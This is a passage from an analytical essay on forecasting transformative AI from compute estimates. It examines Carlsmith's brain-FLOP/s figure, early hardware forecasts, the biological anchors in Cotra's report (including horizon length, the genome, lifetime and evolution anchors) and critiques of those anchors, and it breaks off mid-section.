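The last method estimates the brain's computing power from its internal communication. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain's signals cross between about 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 connections each second. In a small sample of computers, it found about 1.7 billion such crossings per second for each trillion FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, the brain's equivalent is about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. There is no obvious reason to expect the same ratio, since engineers and evolution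 faced different constraints on moving information. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly and has not checked its estimates.

Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required at less than 10%. He points out that he is a philosopher by training, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower numbers.

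If Carlsmith is right, the hardware already existed in 2020. A V100 GPU could run at about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about a billion dollars, could run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith adds that this does not mean AI as capable as the brain is coming soon, because somebody still has to create the software.

### What the estimate takes for granted

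Carlsmith's figure assumes that a fast enough computer could produce the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs, even if the brain is not itself a computer. Most scientists accept this assumption, and Carlsmith does not defend it. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose reject it because they think human mathematical reasoning goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. If they are right, no number of FLOP/s is enough. If the brain relies on quantum effects, an ordinary computer might still match it, but perhaps only with vastly more FLOP/s.

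The estimate also assumes that we can identify the coarsest level of description that still captures everything relevant to performance. This seems to me its most doubtful assumption.

If a computer can match the brain at all, simulating every molecule would presumably be enough, but this would require 10^43 FLOP/s, which is too high to be a useful estimate for forecasting. The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is informative only if simulating spikes and synapses, or something coarser, is enough to match the brain.

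Neuroscientists cannot yet check this. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe and change anything. They found interesting patterns but could not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information from those results.

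Because there is so little evidence, experts' estimates depend a good deal on their starting assumptions. Some use simple models unless given a reason to add complexity, while others start from the full biology and want a reason before leaving anything out. Carlsmith's figure is best read as an uncertain prediction of what neuroscientists will eventually find.

A further assumption is that an AI system can match the brain's performance without copying its mechanism. Philosophers call the general idea that different physical systems can carry out the same function multiple realisability. A better method might need far less computing power than the brain, so the brain's figure is not a minimum. But developers can use only the programs they find, and no engineer or training process may ever discover a program that matches the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, even if one exists.

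Objections about consciousness mostly do not affect the estimate, because Carlsmith defines performance by inputs and outputs and sets aside whether a machine would have experiences or moral status. Someone could hold that no computer will ever have feelings and still accept the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. An AI would also not need feelings to disempower people. Such objections would matter only if consciousness helped the brain perform its tasks in a way that no computation could replace, which would be a version of the claim that computers cannot match the brain at all.

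Other objections concern requirements beyond computing power and leave the figure unchanged. Many tasks require a body as well as a brain, and Carlsmith counts only the brain's share of the work. He also makes the substantial assumption that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain-scale simulation, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

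### The early forecasts

Decades before Cotra, people used figures like these to predict when intelligent machines would arrive. In 1970 I. J. Good, whose argument about self-improving machines Chalmers later took up, predicted that an intelligent machine would be built in 1993, give or take ten years. No such machine had appeared by 2003. The hardware was also late by Moravec's standard, because supercomputers did not reach 10^14 operations per second until about 2005.

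Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have enough computing power to match the brain in the 2020s. By his estimate of 10^14, this was about right, if a $10,000 chip counts as cheap. He expected capable machines to follow closely, since he thought AI tended to improve as fast as researchers got better hardware. Some systems built in the 2020s do outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, although people disagree about whether any matches the brain's full range. But developers train and run the leading systems on far more hardware than one cheap machine, so their arrival does not confirm his estimate for the brain.

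Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used Moravec's 10^14 as a lower estimate. For an upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal to get roughly 10^17. (Carlsmith thinks that 100 signals per second is much too high.) The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

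Both forecasts came true. In October 2005 Bostrom added a postscript noting that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, and by 2020 Fugaku had passed 10^17.

His forecast about software was less accurate. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough for programmers to implement them. The trouble with the 302-neuron worm suggests how optimistic that was. He also thought that backpropagation, a procedure for adjusting a network's parameters, scaled badly beyond a few thousand neurons, but developers now use it to train language models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

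Bostrom set out a case for superhuman AI by about 2033, but explained in 2008 that he thought its arrival by then was less than 50% likely. That date has not yet passed, so his forecast can't be judged yet. Good's forecast plainly failed, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, later used failed forecasts like it to argue against Cotra's method.

Moravec and Bostrom predicted the hardware well, but the fastest computers exceeded Moravec's figure for more than a decade after 2005 without anyone building a machine with human-level intelligence. Perhaps his figure was too low. But their comparison also left out the computation needed to create an intelligent program, and considered only the speed needed to run one. If Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4 is about right, training it on a single V100 at full speed would have taken more than 6,000 years.

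## From the brain to the cost of training an AI

A computer can be fast enough to run a brain-sized model but far too slow to train one, because training means running the model through a vast amount of experience. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation training would take. In the case she considers most likely, a transformative model performs about 10^16 FLOP per second when running at human speed and takes about 3 × 10^34 FLOP to train. In 2020, the billion-dollar supercomputer Fugaku could have run 40 copies of such a model, but it would have needed more than two billion years to train one.

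Her estimates come from six biological anchors. Three, the neural-network anchors, start from the brain's speed, and she gives them a combined weight of 65%. The genome anchor also starts from the brain's speed but takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome. The lifetime anchor uses the total computation a brain performs while a person grows up. The evolution anchor uses the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons.

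### The neural-network anchors

The neural-network anchors share one formula:

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

- *F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
- *P* is the number of parameters.
- *K* × *P*^α is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.

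A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person can in one second. For text, Epoch AI repeats Cotra's example of a person reading three or four words per second. A model that reads 3,000 words in one actual second has therefore had roughly 1,000 subjective seconds.

For *F*, Cotra starts with 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplies by ten to get 10^16, because she thinks the neural networks of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains.

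Cotra derives *P* from *F* using the design of existing networks, which perform about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She expects 0.1 to 10 of these passes per subjective second to be enough, because people speak about 2.5 words a second and take about a quarter of a second to react. The model would then perform 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so it would have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She settles on about 3 × 10^14, which is slightly below her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3.

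She estimates the amount of data with a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of smaller training runs. Her central values are *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, which gives:

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points

That is about two data points per parameter. By the same formula, a model of GPT-3's size needs 1.7 trillion data points, nearly six times the number of tokens GPT-3 was trained on. Cotra extends the formula to a model far larger than any that existed, but the exact exponent has a limited effect. If data had to grow in proportion to parameters from GPT-3's size upward, the total would be a little over four times as large.

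Only *H* is left. For the middle of her three ranges, the median is 8.8 subjective hours, or about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. The full calculation is then:

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

This is about seven times Cotra's reported median of 3 × 10^34 for this anchor. The likely reason is that she gives each input a probability distribution, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the central values. The same shortcut gives about twice her median for the long horizon and 20 times for the short one. If compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, even a factor of 20 moves the date by less than three years.

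### Effective horizon length

The effective horizon length is roughly the amount of data a network must process before it becomes clear whether a small change to its parameters during training helped. The horizon might be a single word for a model learning to predict the next word, or a full sentence for a model learning to answer true-or-false questions about that sentence. For a model learning to run a company by watching companies succeed or fail, it could be years' worth of data.

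Cotra considers everything from one subjective second to a billion (about 32 years), and divides this into three ranges:

- Short: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours.
- Long: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

Moving from the median short horizon to the median long one makes each data point a million times longer. Under the formula, training then takes a million times more computation, even though the estimates of the brain's speed and the model's size stay the same. Cotra calls the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

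Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly neural networks learn. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft for 400,000 subjective years during training, while professional players generally train for a few years. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. She thinks a single model that transforms the economy would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do, for example to do original research in a field where nobody could keep up with it or teach it.

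She doubts that researchers can write such an efficient learning procedure by hand. They could instead use meta-learning, in which ordinary training finds a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar over hundreds of millions of generations, each perhaps months or years long, by selecting animals for their ability to learn. By analogy, it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models learns better.

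This argument describes the default case, and Cotra gives many ways to avoid it. People can reward behaviour that they expect to pay off later, as parents praise a child for brushing her teeth without waiting to see whether she gets cavities. A model could also learn short steps of reasoning and combine them into long plans. Or it might learn a general rule from short examples and apply it to longer ones, as someone who has learned addition can add numbers of any length.

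A model may also be able to learn most of what a long task requires over short periods. A game of Dota typically takes around 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota system, trained with a horizon of about two minutes, learned to beat strong human players. Its fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

When training mixes horizons, the average horizon depends heavily on how many long examples the model needs. If 99% of the data points last one second and 1% last a year, the average is about 3.7 days, in Cotra's medium range. She also considers a case in which some fraction of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if the fraction is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody knows the right fraction, or whether real training fits this pattern.

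Horizon length is also hard to test. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review, concludes that the concept is quite hard to use for numerical predictions of training compute, though it may still offer qualitative insights. The review also notes that researchers dispute how well classical learning theory applies to deep learning, which makes the formula difficult to justify by theory alone. No one can check the formula against a transformative model either, because developers have not trained one.

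### Why METR's time horizon is a different quantity

METR's time horizon measures what a trained model can do by how long tasks take skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. Effective horizon length instead measures how much experience it takes to get useful feedback during training.

The effective horizon of a model's training and the length of the tasks it can complete can differ by a large factor. A model might learn mainly by predicting the next word, with a very short effective horizon, and still complete programming tasks that take a person hours.

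The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats them as much the same thing. He points out that AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are moving through tasks that take hours, according to METR's results. He says the fact that this has not produced AGI rules out the "seconds" anchor.

This doesn't follow, because the short-horizon anchor could be correct even if AGI needs to handle tasks lasting more than a few seconds. Cotra describes two ways it could be correct. Models might transform the world without being able to plan over long periods, or short-horizon training might teach them to plan over long periods anyway. METR's results count somewhat against the first possibility. If anything, they support the second, because developers train language models largely on next-word prediction, and the models can now do much longer tasks.

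They do not establish the second possibility either. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a growing share of improvement comes from additional training in reasoning, mostly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Some of these rewards may come only after a long stretch of work. METR's measurements cannot show how much of a model's ability came from this training and how much from predicting words.

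The short-horizon anchor is also an estimate of an amount of compute, about 10^31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Testing it would require seeing whether training runs of that size produce transformative AI. Grok-3 used roughly 4 × 10^26 FLOP or a little more, which is over four orders of magnitude less. If algorithms improved by 3x a year between 2020 and 2025, its effective compute was about 10^29 FLOP, still only a hundredth of the estimate. The fact that Grok-3 did not transform the world is therefore weak evidence against the anchor.

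Alexander also doubts that AGI requires a horizon of years, because most human projects take less time or can be split into shorter parts. He asks whether the average employee at an AI company even stays for more than a year. This is a reasonable argument about the length of tasks an AI must handle, but employees who split a project already know how to learn. Cotra considered long horizons because it may take a long time to discover whether a model has become better at *learning*, and Alexander's argument doesn't address that.

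### The genome anchor

The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, far less than the 3 × 10^14 parameters of the neural-network anchors, yet it contains the inherited instructions for growing a brain. Evolution searched through possible genomes rather than every possible setting of every synapse. The genome anchor assumes that AI researchers could do something similar.

Cotra keeps the model's speed at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second but sets the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8. Her scaling law then gives about 2 × 10^10 data points, some 30,000 times fewer than before. Each data point covers a long time, though, because a genome's fitness becomes clear only over a lifetime. She uses horizons of 1 to 32 years and reports a median requirement of about 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

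Taken literally, this requires a very unusual program. It would perform more than ten million FLOP per parameter each second, while the maximum in Cotra's range for ordinary networks is 1,000. Designing it might require researchers to understand how genes build a brain, or to invent something equally good. If there were an easy way to get strong results with so few parameters, developers would probably have used it already, because it would have saved them a lot of money.

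Cotra finds another interpretation more plausible, in which a developer trains an ordinary, large network and the genome indicates only how much of its learning needs long-horizon experience. Even so, she gives the anchor a weight of only 10%, partly because of a calculation about mice.

A mouse has about as much genetic information as a person. Suppose a model somewhat smaller than a mouse brain, running at 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, could learn to pick up new video games as quickly as people do, and that an hour of play makes one data point. If the number of data points needed depends on genome size, training the model would have cost only two or three million dollars at the prices Cotra assumes. If it depends on the size of an ordinary network, training would have cost about $200 million. By 2020 nobody had built such a model despite attempts, which fits the higher estimate better.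 The argument is suggestive, but it depends on a guess about how small a brain can be and still learn video games.

### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor takes a more direct route. Cotra allows a billion seconds, or about 32 years, for a person to reach full ability:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Developers have already trained models with more compute than the lifetime figure. Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 is 20 times the lifetime figure, and the estimate for Grok-3 is at least 400 times.

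These models are not transformative, at least on any demanding reading of the definition, so the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24 FLOP was too low for the methods developers had. That much compute might still be enough if someone finds a way to train a machine as efficiently as people learn. The estimate of the brain's speed may also be right, since the mistake may be the assumption that developers can already train networks that efficiently. If the brain instead performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range for his mechanistic method, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, more than was used to train GPT-4.

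Cotra had adjusted the figure upwards before any of these models existed. Her reasons were:

- Existing models needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 saw about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job involving language.
- An inefficient network costs more twice over. It performs more computation per second, and because it has more parameters, it also needs more data.
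- Growing up is more like manufacturing a brain than running one. A brief comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, found that human technology tends to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse than nature in the cost of manufacturing, compared with 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy use.
- Babies may be born with a head start from evolution, such as a rough grasp of faces, physical objects and language.

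Cotra settled on a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", which raised the median to 10^27 FLOP. She then adjusted for the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around a million dollars to train. If a few times more computation could have transformed the economy, some company would presumably have paid for it. So she gave almost no probability to requirements below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and moved its median to 10^28.

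Even the adjusted figure is hard to reconcile with the formula behind the neural-network anchors. The two fit only if a transformative model could be about the size of GPT-3 or a few times larger and learn from data points lasting 1 to 10 seconds, or if developers could train a very large model on much less data than past trends suggest. Cotra considers both unlikely and gives the anchor 5%. Grok-3, at about 10^29 effective FLOP after the allowance for better algorithms, is above the anchor's adjusted median, which is a reason to reduce the 5% further.

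MacAskill and Moorhouse's remark that language models seem to learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people also depends on the unadjusted lifetime figure. They compare that figure with an imagined GPT-6, so the ratio is not a measurement of any existing model. They suppose that human-level ability would take 10^29 FLOP. If it took 10^27, the ratio would be 1,000, and if it took 10^31, it would be ten million. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, would produce the same range of ratios even if the 10^29 FLOP were unchanged.

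The ratio also compares computation, not data, and the two comparisons can give opposite results. GPT-3 was trained on a hundred lifetimes of text, but its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the lifetime figure, because it performed far less computation on each word than a brain supposedly does. It also learned much less than a person does.

A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, whereas a network starts with random parameters. If we included that evolution, at 10^41 FLOP, language models would look extremely efficient by comparison. MacAskill and Moorhouse qualify their comparison with "on some ways of measuring". The ratio gives some support to their modest claim that algorithms can still improve a lot, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much.

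### Combining the anchors

The table lists Cotra's median requirement for each anchor, assuming 2020 algorithms, and the probability she gives it.

| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
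| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are too low | none given | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different numbers for the short and long horizons, with weights of 15% and 20% and medians of 10^32 and 10^37, respectively.

For the last row, Cotra assumes that no transformative AI arrives this century. She thinks someone could defend giving this possibility a probability of 25% instead of 10%, but she doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

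The weights are her judgements, and she says reasonable people may choose different ones. Each anchor has a wide distribution, so the anchors overlap a good deal, which their medians don't show. She multiplies each anchor's distribution by its weight and adds the results to get the overall distribution.

Alexander observes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon neural network, which has a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. In the table, the rows above the medium-horizon anchor add up to 35%, and so do the rows below it. Half the probability therefore lies below roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, which is also the median of the medium-horizon anchor alone.

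So someone who finds the evolution anchor absurd, or the lifetime anchor naive, need not reject the median forecast for that reason. But the cancellation depends on the weights. Cotra gives an 80% probability that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but she can see how someone might give only one-third. That person would put the other two-thirds on the evolution anchor or on no anchor at all, which would raise the median by many orders of magnitude.

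The choice of horizon can also matter, although Alexander thinks it makes little difference over so many orders of magnitude. Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Compute would take 14 years to grow that much at half an order of magnitude a year, or seven years at a full order of magnitude a year.

Removing the extreme anchors also changes the probabilities of early and late dates much more than the median. Most of the chance of very early transformative AI comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and the last row caps the probability at 90%. This matters for Carlsmith because he cites Cotra's probability for 2070, not her median date. Keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would probably raise that probability, because it would remove the cases in which training is far more expensive or no affordable amount of computation is enough.

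## Evolution as an estimate of the cost of intelligence

The evolution anchor has the highest median of Cotra's six anchors, at about 10^41 FLOP. She doubts that training a transformative model would take that much and uses the anchor mainly as a near-upper bound. Natural selection produced human intelligence, so repeating all the computation involved should be enough, and Cotra leaves only a 10% chance that training would take more.

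People argued from evolution to AI before anyone attached a number of FLOP to the argument. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before engineers managed it. Chalmers reasoned that if a mechanical process without foresight could produce human intelligence, people probably can too. The anchor turns this into a claim about quantity:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
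2. The nervous systems of the animals involved performed about 10^41 FLOP.
3. A second search on the same scale would probably succeed too.
4. Human designers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection.
5. An AI with human-level intelligence would be transformative.
6. So about 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough to train transformative AI.

The claims about natural selection's success (1) and about human-level AI (5) are fairly safe. The other three premises need testing.

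### Counting the nervous systems

The figure comes from one multiplication:

10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s each × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

The time runs from the first animals with neurons, roughly 600 million years ago. That is closer to 2 × 10^16 seconds, but the estimate is too rough for a factor of two to matter. The animals counted are nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any moment. The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so 10^4 FLOP/s per worm allows a little over one FLOP per synapse per second.

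Carlsmith's uncertain figure for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, hardly affects the evolution anchor, which depends much more on the number of nematodes and the compute needed to simulate each one. At that figure, seven billion people perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25, and there have been billions of people for only a tiny part of the period the anchor covers. Even if seven billion people had been alive throughout the last million years, they would have contributed about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, or 0.2% of the total.

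*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) bases its estimate on a different small animal, the insect. It assumes 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplies by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Simulating these for a billion years with a very simple model, at 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, would take about 3 × 10^44 FLOP, some 3,000 times Cotra's figure. With more or less detailed neuron models, the paper's range runs from about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, though its inputs seem to imply a lower end about three orders of magnitude higher. Cotra says she has not investigated her own inputs very thoroughly, and she uses a wide distribution around 10^41.

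### The missing environment

Both calculations count what happened inside the animals but not in their environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that this could make the figure too low by many orders of magnitude, though he doesn't know how many. Just as a computer training a program to play Go has to keep track of the board as well as run the program, a computer rerunning evolution would also have to simulate whatever the animals saw, ate and ran away from.

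In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected estimates of the compute needed to simulate the environment. One of Sempere's reference points is Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. Running one copy for a billion years would add around 10^28 FLOP, which is negligible next to the 10^41 FLOP for nervous systems. But one copy could hardly hold 10^21 animals. If each animal needed its own world of that quality, the environment would require 5 × 10^48 FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the nervous systems. A blogger estimated that simulating every molecule would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think even that is too low for the method, because it allows only one FLOP per atom per second.

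Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is one that copies nature closely. A simpler artificial world could reward abstract reasoning directly, and a short test might show how capable an animal is without simulating its whole life. This is plausible, but it loses part of the anchor's appeal. Evolution succeeded in the real world, where no one had to compute the physics, and nobody has shown that it would also succeed in a simplified substitute. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that would be enough. They stopped partly because they would have been speculating about what evolution might have required instead of measuring what it did require.

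They tried to use energy to limit the figure instead, starting from a calculation by the researcher Ege Erdil. Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. By Landauer's principle, that is enough energy for at most 10^47 bit erasures a year at the temperature of outer space. Erdil reduced this by about 11 orders of magnitude because Earth is warmer, a FLOP takes many erasures, real systems fall far short of the limit, and most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution. That left 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

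Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body, which they calculated from a person's daily calories and the brain's estimated FLOP/s. They assumed that the average joule reaching Earth produced less computation than a joule of food does in a person. This gave an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a fifth of Cotra's figure. Counting only the energy used by the brain raised the bound to 6 × 10^40 FLOP.

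I would not put much weight on these numbers. Earth's energy budget over a billion years is 4 × 10^33 joules. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, so the whole budget would power about 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The published bound is more than six orders of magnitude lower, so it must include further deductions or a much lower figure for the brain. Ahuja and Schmidt also released the work as an unpolished draft.

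Even if the bound is right, it covers only the computation that took place in living things, so it does not answer Sempere. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Lowering the anchor by a factor of five would also make little difference to a forecast, bringing the date forward by less than a year and a half at a growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year.

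### Searching better than natural selection

As a search for intelligence, natural selection was mostly wasted effort. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring if its brain uses too much energy or takes too long to mature. Much selection went into contests unrelated to intelligence, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations kept recurring. Cotra adds that populations were as large as their habitats could feed, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that luck often decided which animals survived.

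Modern training also gets more information from each attempt than evolution does. Natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves, while backpropagation computes how to adjust every parameter in a network. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding selection's inefficiencies could plausibly save many orders of magnitude of compute, but they cannot say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders.

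Experience with neural networks suggests that producing intelligence can take far less computation than evolution used. Cotra estimates that nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP every second, so by Epoch AI's estimate, training GPT-4 took about as much computation as two seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt note that, taken literally, the evolution anchor implies GPT-4 should be about as capable as the most advanced nematode. A reply to the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* concludes that the anchor deserves no further consideration because it fails to account for the success of deep learning. That is a good reason not to use 10^41 FLOP as a best guess, but the figure can still be used as an upper bound, since an upper bound can be far above the true value.

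A better reason to doubt that designers would do at least as well as evolution is that evolution searched through different brain designs, while a developer usually chooses one design and then trains its parameters. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, thinks evolution explored a much larger space of designs than the algorithms of 2020 cover. If human-level intelligence needs a design those algorithms don't cover, a longer training run won't find it. Designers could imitate natural selection instead, but they might then need a rich simulated world, and the estimate would again have to include the compute to run it.

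Cotra expects designers to do better than evolution but still centres her estimate on 10^41. She calls this an easy "fudge" to account for computation she may have missed, such as simulating the DNA of early animals.

### Evolution may have been lucky

Suppose that life exists on a vast number of planets and that intelligence evolves on only one in a million of them. A designer who repeated Earth's evolution once would almost certainly fail, and would need about a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP, to have a good chance of success. But everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did, so its evolution on Earth may be only weak evidence of how likely it was. This is called an observer-selection effect.

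Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop intelligence. Under "Hard Intelligence", only one planet with life in 10^1000 does. How strongly our own existence supports either hypothesis depends on a disputed rule of reasoning, which they illustrate with a coin toss.

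God tosses a fair coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then you learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, called your reference class. Here the class is everyone God created. On heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, but on tails only 1% are. Your discovery therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

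The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is itself evidence for hypotheses on which there are more observers like you. Before you learn your room number, you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. The room number then cancels this advantage:

| Rule | Before you learn your room | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
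|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails equally likely | Heads 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | Tails 100 times as likely | Heads and tails equally likely |

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whichever hypothesis is true. So under SSA alone, the fact that intelligence evolved here does not favour Non-hard over Hard Intelligence. SIA favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of 10^1000, because 10^1000 times as many planets would contain observers like us, and no realistic evidence could outweigh that factor.

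Accepting SIA would rescue the evolutionary argument, but SIA also requires anyone who gives the slightest probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find this kind of conclusion objectionable.

SIA also helps a compute estimate less than it first appears to. Under SIA, only observers in our situation count, meaning those who evolved late in their planet's life and see no aliens. If intelligence arose quickly everywhere, fewer civilisations would be in that situation. Under SIA, intelligence could therefore still be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, and each order of magnitude could add another to the anchor.

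### What other animals and the fossil record add

Without the self-indication assumption (SIA), we need evidence that our existence does not guarantee we would see. Our existence requires every necessary step to have happened at least once among our ancestors, but it does not require any step to have happened twice. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently.

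The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If evolving this level of intelligence from a wormlike ancestor took extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for it to have happened several times on one planet.

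This does not rule out luck in the evolution of human intelligence. Nervous systems evolved only once, and the shared ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins that were already present in a common ancestor. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other tasks.

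The step from crow-level or ape-level intelligence to ours might have been the hard one, because no other living species has made it. But the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following, which weakens this evidence. Humans have occupied the niche of a technological species and caused mass extinctions, including those of all other hominids.

The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is also evidence of how difficult it was to evolve. Suppose it required *n* hard steps in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time *t* is then proportional to *t*^*n*, so among planets that succeed, the share that do so by a fraction *f* of their habitable life is *f*^*n*. Intelligence took about 4.4 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, or 80%. With seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful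 planets would have been this early. With 100 steps, the share would be about two in ten billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and it is very unlikely that more than one fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A step with odds of one in 10^20 would leave much the same record as one with odds of one in a hundred, because we only see the planet where it succeeded. For a compute estimate, when the step occurred matters more than how unlikely it was. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, it came before the first neurons, where Cotra's count begins, and designers don't have to repeat it.

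Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the evidence perhaps moderately supports the evolutionary argument. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that correcting for observer selection would raise the anchor by at most six orders of magnitude, to 10^47. The correction might be zero if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because under his model, hard steps should be hundreds of millions of years apart.

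### When the anchor works as an upper bound

These objections combine by multiplication:

computation needed = 10^41 × environment factor × attempts per success ÷ designers' savings

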